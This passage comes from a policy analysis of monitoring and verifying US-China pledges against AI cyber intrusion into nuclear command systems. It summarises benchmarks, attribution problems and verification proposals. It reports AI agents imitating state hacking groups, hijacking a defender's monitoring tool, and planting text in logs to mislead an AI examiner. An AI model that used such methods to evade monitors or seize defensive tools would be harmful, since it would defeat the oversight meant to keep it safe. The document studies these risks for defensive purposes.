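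The American side has a different weakness. Baptista and Chen report that responsibility for AI is spread over several agencies in Washington, whereas China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms control department. At the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises this mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Whoever answers a call about the air base agent would need quick access to the cyber command's logs and permission to discuss them, and a treasury official is unlikely to have either.

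Lonergan defends the September arrangements on modest grounds. She acknowledges that they have no enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control, but sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, a channel is worth having if it occasionally delays a bad decision by an hour, even if it cannot prove that an agent malfunctioned. Freeman's objection is therefore a stronger argument against relying on the channel than against building it.

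A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a close precedent. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty falls on the state that detects the interference, so the two sides can talk before a suspected intruder confesses. Washington and Beijing have no public equivalent, but they could use the new channel for such notices without first defining human control.

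A hotline also has to keep working during an attack. Murphy (2026) asks in *Lost Signals* whether leaders can still trust nuclear hotlines when they need them most. Jiang recommends new hotlines for extreme situations, such as a cyberattack or AI interference that paralyses power and communications. A hotline that shared satellites or software with the networks under attack might fail along with them. The silence could then look like Freeman's unanswered call, and officials would have to guess whether the other side was unable or unwilling to reply.

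## Does AI-assisted defence make a pledge easier to monitor?

AI-assisted defence makes intruders easier to find but helps much less in identifying who sent them. As detection improves, a government that finds no intruders in its nuclear command, control and communications systems has better reason to believe that its rival is keeping a pledge. But if AI also helps criminals, militants and smaller states to break in, finding an intruder becomes weaker evidence against that rival.

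To monitor its own networks, a government records its computers' activity, flags anything unusual, searches for hidden footholds, plants decoys, reconstructs any intrusion and tries to work out who was responsible. Public tests of AI on these tasks use ordinary computers, so they provide only indirect evidence of how AI would perform on NC3 systems.

### Collecting records and raising alarms

At the radar station in the earlier example, each computer can record which programs it runs, which files they open and which machines they contact. Defenders copy these records to a separate machine, because an intruder may try to delete them. The records soon become too numerous for people to read. For *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks and recorded what the computers did. One three-minute scenario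 produced almost 1.8 million lines of records, which software condensed to 3,189.

A nuclear network may be easier to monitor than an office network, because it probably carries the same few kinds of message every day, so anything new stands out. But some old equipment may keep few records, and operators may need a new nuclear certification before they can add software that collects more of them.

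Older security tools compare activity with a list of known attacks, or raise an alarm when a count passes a fixed limit. They react slowly to zero-days and produce many false alarms, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). AI can help write the rules for these tools. One system in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) turned attack reports into candidate rules with 92% precision (the share of its results that were correct) and 98% recall (the share of correct results it found). But these rules cover only methods that somebody has already reported.

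A language model can also read the records and judge what looks wrong. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on records in which as few as 0.004% of events were malicious. On the simplest group of records, precision averaged 89% and the models wrongly flagged 0.008% of harmless events. On a noisier group, precision fell to 61% and the false-alarm rate rose to 0.128%. In a network that logs ten million harmless events a day, these rates would produce 800 and 12,800 false alarms a day respectively. Real monitoring would be harder, because the test records covered only the period around each known attack.

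Analysts then have to separate real attacks from false alarms. Anand and colleagues tested five models released in 2025 on this task. In one set of records, every model caught all five attacks, but the models also flagged between 8% and 80% of the harmless extracts. In another set, one model made no mistakes while another missed three of the five attacks. The models were especially likely to flag unusual names and bursts of activity. Nuclear software probably contains many names that no public model was trained on, so it might set off even more false alarms.

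### Searching for a hidden foothold

A patient intruder may not trigger any alarm, so defenders also need threat hunting, which *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) defines as a proactive search for threats that evade automated detection. Threat hunting matters a great deal for a restraint pledge because a state that cheats will try to avoid alarms, but it is also the defensive task at which AI has done worst.

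Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, tested five models on databases of 75,000 to 135,000 records from simulated attacks, with no hint of where to look. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports a comparison in which the same model averaged 46%, below the pass mark of 50%. The two figures probably measure different things, but no model passed in either report.

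The 3.8% figure understates the defenders' chances of detecting an intruder, because one correct flag may be enough. Those chances depend heavily on how many malicious events the intruder leaves. If the model has an independent 3.8% chance of flagging each one, it will catch at least one of 100 about 98% of the time, but at least one of ten only about 32% of the time.

Models do better when someone points them to the right records. In one test by Anand and colleagues, each model found at least two of four footholds, and one found all four, but no model found more than seven of 19 moves from one computer to another. The tests excluded some attacks that last a very long time, because searching that much data with a language model would cost too much. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which tests whether models can spot disloyal employees, covers 51 days of records, but the models read them through a moving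 seven-day window. A foothold that contacts the attacker once a month would appear in such a window at most once.

These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably do better. Spending more on the search may help less than using a newer model. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models' performance at different budgets. Raising the limit per hacking task from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the success rate of the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash from 76% to 86%. Doubling its limit for defensive investigations to $4.20 barely changed its score, from 73.0% to 73.9%. The strongest defensive models made fewer, better-chosen searches.

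### Decoys and reconstruction

Defenders can also plant decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch. At the radar station, they might leave a false password in a maintenance folder and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Such an alarm has fewer innocent explanations than an unusual burst of traffic, though a curious employee or an automatic scan could still set it off. The decoy also misses any intruder who doesn't use it.

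AI agents make a new kind of decoy possible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a distinctive signal, such as an invented reference code, in text that an intruding agent will read. If the agent runs on a company's model, the code enters that company's logs, which the company can search to find the customer's account. The method was nearly perfect when the agent's owner was not trying to avoid it. For owners who rewrite incoming text, the researchers hide the signal in details the agent needs to do its job.

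The method does not cover agents that run entirely on their owner's computers, as a state's agents might. The defender also needs the AI company's help, and an American company is unlikely to search its logs at Beijing's request for signs of an American military operation. The method might be more useful for clearing a rival, since the defender has good reason to stop suspecting it if the logs lead to a criminal's account.

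Once defenders find a sign of an intrusion, they work out how the intruder got in, where they went and what they took. Kassianik and colleagues tested AI models on this task using recorded attacks against a fictional company, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points. That score probably overstates its ability, because the models received findings from earlier in the investigation for 23 of the 31 questions. The test has also been public for years, and some models could answer many questions without seeing the attack records.

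A model can identify suspicious events correctly and still fail to connect them. Two models tested on one of Sun and colleagues' datasets raised no false alarms but missed too much to reconstruct the attack. Real intruders also tamper with the evidence. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes an AI system for investigating intruders who erase whole logs, falsify times or disguise which program started another. The system needs reliable clues from a separate alarm system to begin.

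### Who sent the intruder?

To attribute an intrusion, investigators compare the intruder's tools, servers and habits with those of known groups. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) breaks attribution into separate judgements, including whether the intruder reused servers from an earlier attack and whether somebody planted a false clue.

AI can help with some of these judgements. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, used older machine-learning methods and ChatGPT to analyse a January 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government. The evidence overlapped with the work of one unit of Russian military intelligence but pointed more strongly to another, especially when the language model received additional intelligence. Confusing the two units would hardly matter for a pledge, because Russia would be responsible for both. But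 the researchers could compare the model's answer with one from other reports, which an investigator who finds a new intruder in a nuclear network would not have.

AI can also make one hacking group look like another. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, using public profiles of their methods. The agents broke into a simulated company network in all ten attempts, despite an AI defender. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now pass for state hackers, which undermines attribution based on behaviour.

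The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. Different groups share many techniques, and a match with a published profile might not fool an investigator who has intercepted messages or human sources. On a simulated military network, all ten attempts failed or stalled. Someone who wants to frame Russia for an attack on American NC3 still has to break into it, which may be harder than copying Russian methods.

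Monitoring tools can also help an intruder. In eight of the experiment's ten attacks on the company network, the agents took over the defender's monitoring tool and used it to control other machines. A similar tool installed throughout NC3 could give an intruder access to many systems at once.

Even a firm attribution may leave important questions about responsibility open. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ask separately which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and answering one question does not settle the others. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017. Reused code and servers linked the program to their unit, but no public record shows who authorised its spread beyond Ukraine.

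How much this matters depends on the pledge.

| Promise | What the victim has to establish | What its own records can show |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | The rival was in the network | The intrusion, and perhaps clues to who was behind it |
| No disruption | The rival caused damage or falsified data | The damage, though an ordinary fault may look similar |
| Human decision | Nobody in the rival's government decided on the attack | Almost nothing about who decided |

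A no-entry pledge is the easiest to monitor because the victim does not have to work out whether a foothold was meant for spying or for a later attack, which may not be clear from its code. A human-decision pledge is the hardest because the crucial evidence is in the rival's offices.

### What would an alarm prove?

Suppose a government believes there is a 10% chance that its rival has secretly broken a no-entry pledge this year. If the rival has cheated, the government has a 60% chance of finding the intruder and blaming the rival. If not, the government still has a 5% chance of blaming the rival, perhaps because a criminal group broke in. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published real ones for NC3.

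In 1,000 such years, the rival would cheat in 100, and the government would catch it in 60 of them. The government would also wrongly blame the rival in 45 of the 900 honest years. It would therefore blame the rival in 105 years and be right in 60 of them, or 57%. In the 895 years when it did not blame the rival, the rival would have cheated in 40, or 4.5%.

Suspicion of a rival after monitoring depends on *p*, the initial chance that it has cheated, *d*, the chance of detecting cheating, and *f*, the chance of wrongly blaming an honest rival. After an alarm, the chance that the rival has cheated is *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. Without an alarm, it is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

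| Detection | Wrong blame | Chance the rival cheated, after an alarm | Chance the rival cheated, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |

In the second row, AI has improved only detection, so an alarm and the absence of one are both more informative. In the third, AI has also helped more outsiders break in and look like the rival. The absence of an alarm is still far more reassuring than it was with 60% detection, but two out of three alarms are false.

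Once wrong blame is that common, detecting more intruders hardly helps. Perfect detection would raise the 33% only to 36%, while cutting wrong blame back to 5% would raise it to 67%. A government in this position should spend additional money on identifying third parties rather than on detection.

The government's starting suspicion also matters. If a crisis had already led it to put the chance of cheating at 50%, the same alarm would raise that estimate to 82%, whereas a calm government should remain doubtful.

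Wrong blame also harms honest rivals. At a 20% rate of wrong blame, an honest rival has about a 67% chance of facing at least one false accusation in five years, compared with 23% at a 5% rate. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even though it complied. If the victim punishes every alarm with a loss of *L*, cheating raises the rival's expected loss by only (*d* − *f*)*L*, which is 0.55*L* in the first row, 0.85*L* in the second and 0.70*L* in the third. In theory, the conditions in the third row deter cheating better than those in the first, but only if the victim is willing to punish a rival that is probably innocent.

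Several years in a row without a detection are weaker evidence of compliance than they seem. If the yearly searches were independent and each had a 60% chance of detecting cheating, five years without a detection would lower the probability of continuous cheating from 10% to about 0.15%. But a foothold that escapes one search will often escape the next, because the defenders are using similar tools. A search with much better tools would be much more informative than another year of searching with similar ones.

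### Accusing a rival reveals what the defender can see

Suppose the defenders at the radar station use the false password to catch an intruder. If they show the rival this evidence, its operators will be warier of passwords left in folders. If they keep the evidence secret, the rival can deny the intrusion. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing evidence of cheating can weaken a state's ability to detect it later or make other states less willing to comply.

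In the example above, if revealing the method reduced detection from 90% to 60%, the chance of undetected cheating after a silent year would rise from 1.2% to 4.5%. The accusation might still be worth making, especially if it got the rival to withdraw from several networks. But a government may prefer to save its best methods for a more dangerous intrusion.

A state that finds an intruder could also say nothing and watch. Watching might reveal the intruder's purpose, but few commanders would knowingly leave a foreign agent in a system that carries launch orders. Quietly removing the foothold would not hide the discovery for long, because the rival would notice that it had lost access.

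A defender could also accuse the rival using evidence that is safe to publish. The American case over NotPetya drew on reused code and on servers linked to an earlier operation, but the indictment came three years after the attack. AI might find such evidence faster, so the defender could keep its more sensitive evidence secret. But reused code and familiar habits are also the clues that an impostor with AI can copy most easily.

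### Why not inspect the other side?

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. If no level of inspection does both, the sides will agree only if each can monitor the other well enough on its own. They find this problem in Iraq in the 1990s, where the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could have helped the United States overthrow him.

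The problem is especially severe for cyber units. The files that could prove American agents stayed out of Chinese NC3 would also reveal which other Chinese networks they had entered and which exploits they had used. China could then close those routes or copy the exploits. The United States would learn just as much from inspecting a Chinese unit, so both countries have good reason to refuse inspection.

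A pledge that relies on own-network monitoring avoids this trade-off. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, their condition for a deal without inspections is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful attempt, *S* is the value the deal creates, *G* is the gain from successful cheating, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss from the deal's collapse, and the right side is its expected gain.

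Suppose *S* is 50, *G* is 100 and *k* is 5. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, the deal holds as long as τ is at least 12.5%. If AI doubles that chance to 40%, τ has to be at least 50%. Better intruders can therefore cancel out a large improvement in monitoring. The τ required in practice may be even higher, because the model assumes that everyone learns at once when cheating succeeds. Unlike many states with a new weapon, a state with a new foothold does not want others to know about it.

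Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships. But a restraint pledge has an advantage over a ban on cyber weapons because it forbids an act that takes place on the victim's own computers, where the victim can look for evidence without entering the other country.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972 because satellites had made it possible to monitor missiles from above. AI-assisted defence could also make a no-entry pledge possible to monitor if it became reliable enough. But it would be harder to tell who had broken the pledge, because an intruder in a warning network could belong to almost anyone, whereas the owner of a missile silo photographed in Siberia is clear from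 its location.

### What a government could show about its own agents

A government might still want to offer evidence of its own, particularly after a false accusation. It could start by making its agents' logs tamper-evident. Each entry would include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break every link after it. If the government regularly deposited the latest fingerprint with a neutral country, it could not rewrite the log undetected. Companies already use this technique. It shows that nobody has altered the log, but not that the log was accurate or complete when it was written.

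The government could also show that its software blocked agents from a list of excluded targets. The two countries could do this without exchanging lists by using an existing cryptographic method that reveals any entries the two lists share but keeps the rest secret. One country would enter the systems its agents had visited, and the other would enter its NC3 systems. Either could submit a false list, though. Many private networks also reuse the same internal addresses, which would produce false matches. The second country could also enter its ordinary military systems to find out where it had been hacked.

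More ambitiously, an AI examiner could read the secret logs and report only whether the agents had complied. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 offers a partial precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that the treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a device that measured neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI has no equivalent of this physical measurement, which experts on both sides could check for themselves. An AI examiner would have only the logs, which the state that produces them may have invented.

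*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes computing clusters, with security that both sides can confirm, that take in large amounts of data but release only a small result, such as a verdict on compliance. The proposal covers the development and use of large AI models. If it were applied to cyber operations, both countries would have to trust the hardware, the building and the system that examines the logs. Each would worry that the other had hidden a back door in that system or planted text in the logs to mislead it.

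A rival that chooses the questions can also learn secrets from the verdicts. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one system among about a million. The two sides could reduce this risk by fixing the question in advance and asking it only once or twice a year.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking some declared AI work by running it again in a data centre that both sides trust. To rerun a hacking agent's mission, the operators would have to supply recordings of the target network's replies, because the network would have changed since the mission. Those recordings would be among the government's most sensitive secrets.

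| Technique | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | In commercial use | Entries may be false or missing from the start |
| Software that blocks listed targets | In commercial use | The list may omit or mislabel a nuclear system |
| Secret comparison of two lists | Exists, but no known use for NC3 | Either side can submit a false list |
| AI examiner that reports only a verdict | Proposal | Both sides have to trust it |
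| Re-running an agent's work | Proposal | It exposes the mission to the data centre |

Coe and Vaynman consider a simpler alternative, a neutral monitor that sees everything but reveals only whether a state is complying. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but a state may fear that the monitor is biased or that a rival will spy on the monitor. Such fears are reasonable, since the CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

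A country's own legislature could do some of the checking. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive operations by autonomous cyber systems. The committee could question the responsible officials in private, where they would find it harder to maintain a false story than on paper. But of the six democratic oversight bodies studied, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. China has no comparable institution and would have little reason to trust an American committee's assurances.

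Governments could start with exercises that involve no real secrets. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 workshop that recommended joint security tests and shared information about incidents. The two countries could release known agents into a test network and measure how often each side's defenders found them and correctly identified which one was responsible. Perry World House notes that testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than classified programmes. The results would not apply directly to NC3, but they would be better than the assumed rates in the table of alarms.

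### Systems nobody declared

All these checks on the pledging state are limited because its records cover only the systems it has declared. A government that wanted to cheat could keep perfect logs for a declared agent while running a second one on undeclared computers.

Suppose again that the chance of cheating is 10%, and that a government that cheats would use an undeclared system 95% of the time. Even if an examiner catches every violation by a declared agent, a clean report lowers the chance of cheating only to about 9.5%. Better cryptography would not change that figure, because the undeclared system produces no records to examine.

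The same records would be much more useful after an accident. A government that means to keep its pledge has no reason to hide the agent that strayed into the bomber unit's command post, so the agent's logs could show where its map was wrong. To find a deliberately hidden system, the rival would have to rely on traces in its own networks, spies, or a whistleblower in the other country's cyber command. It could rarely show evidence from a spy without endangering the spy.
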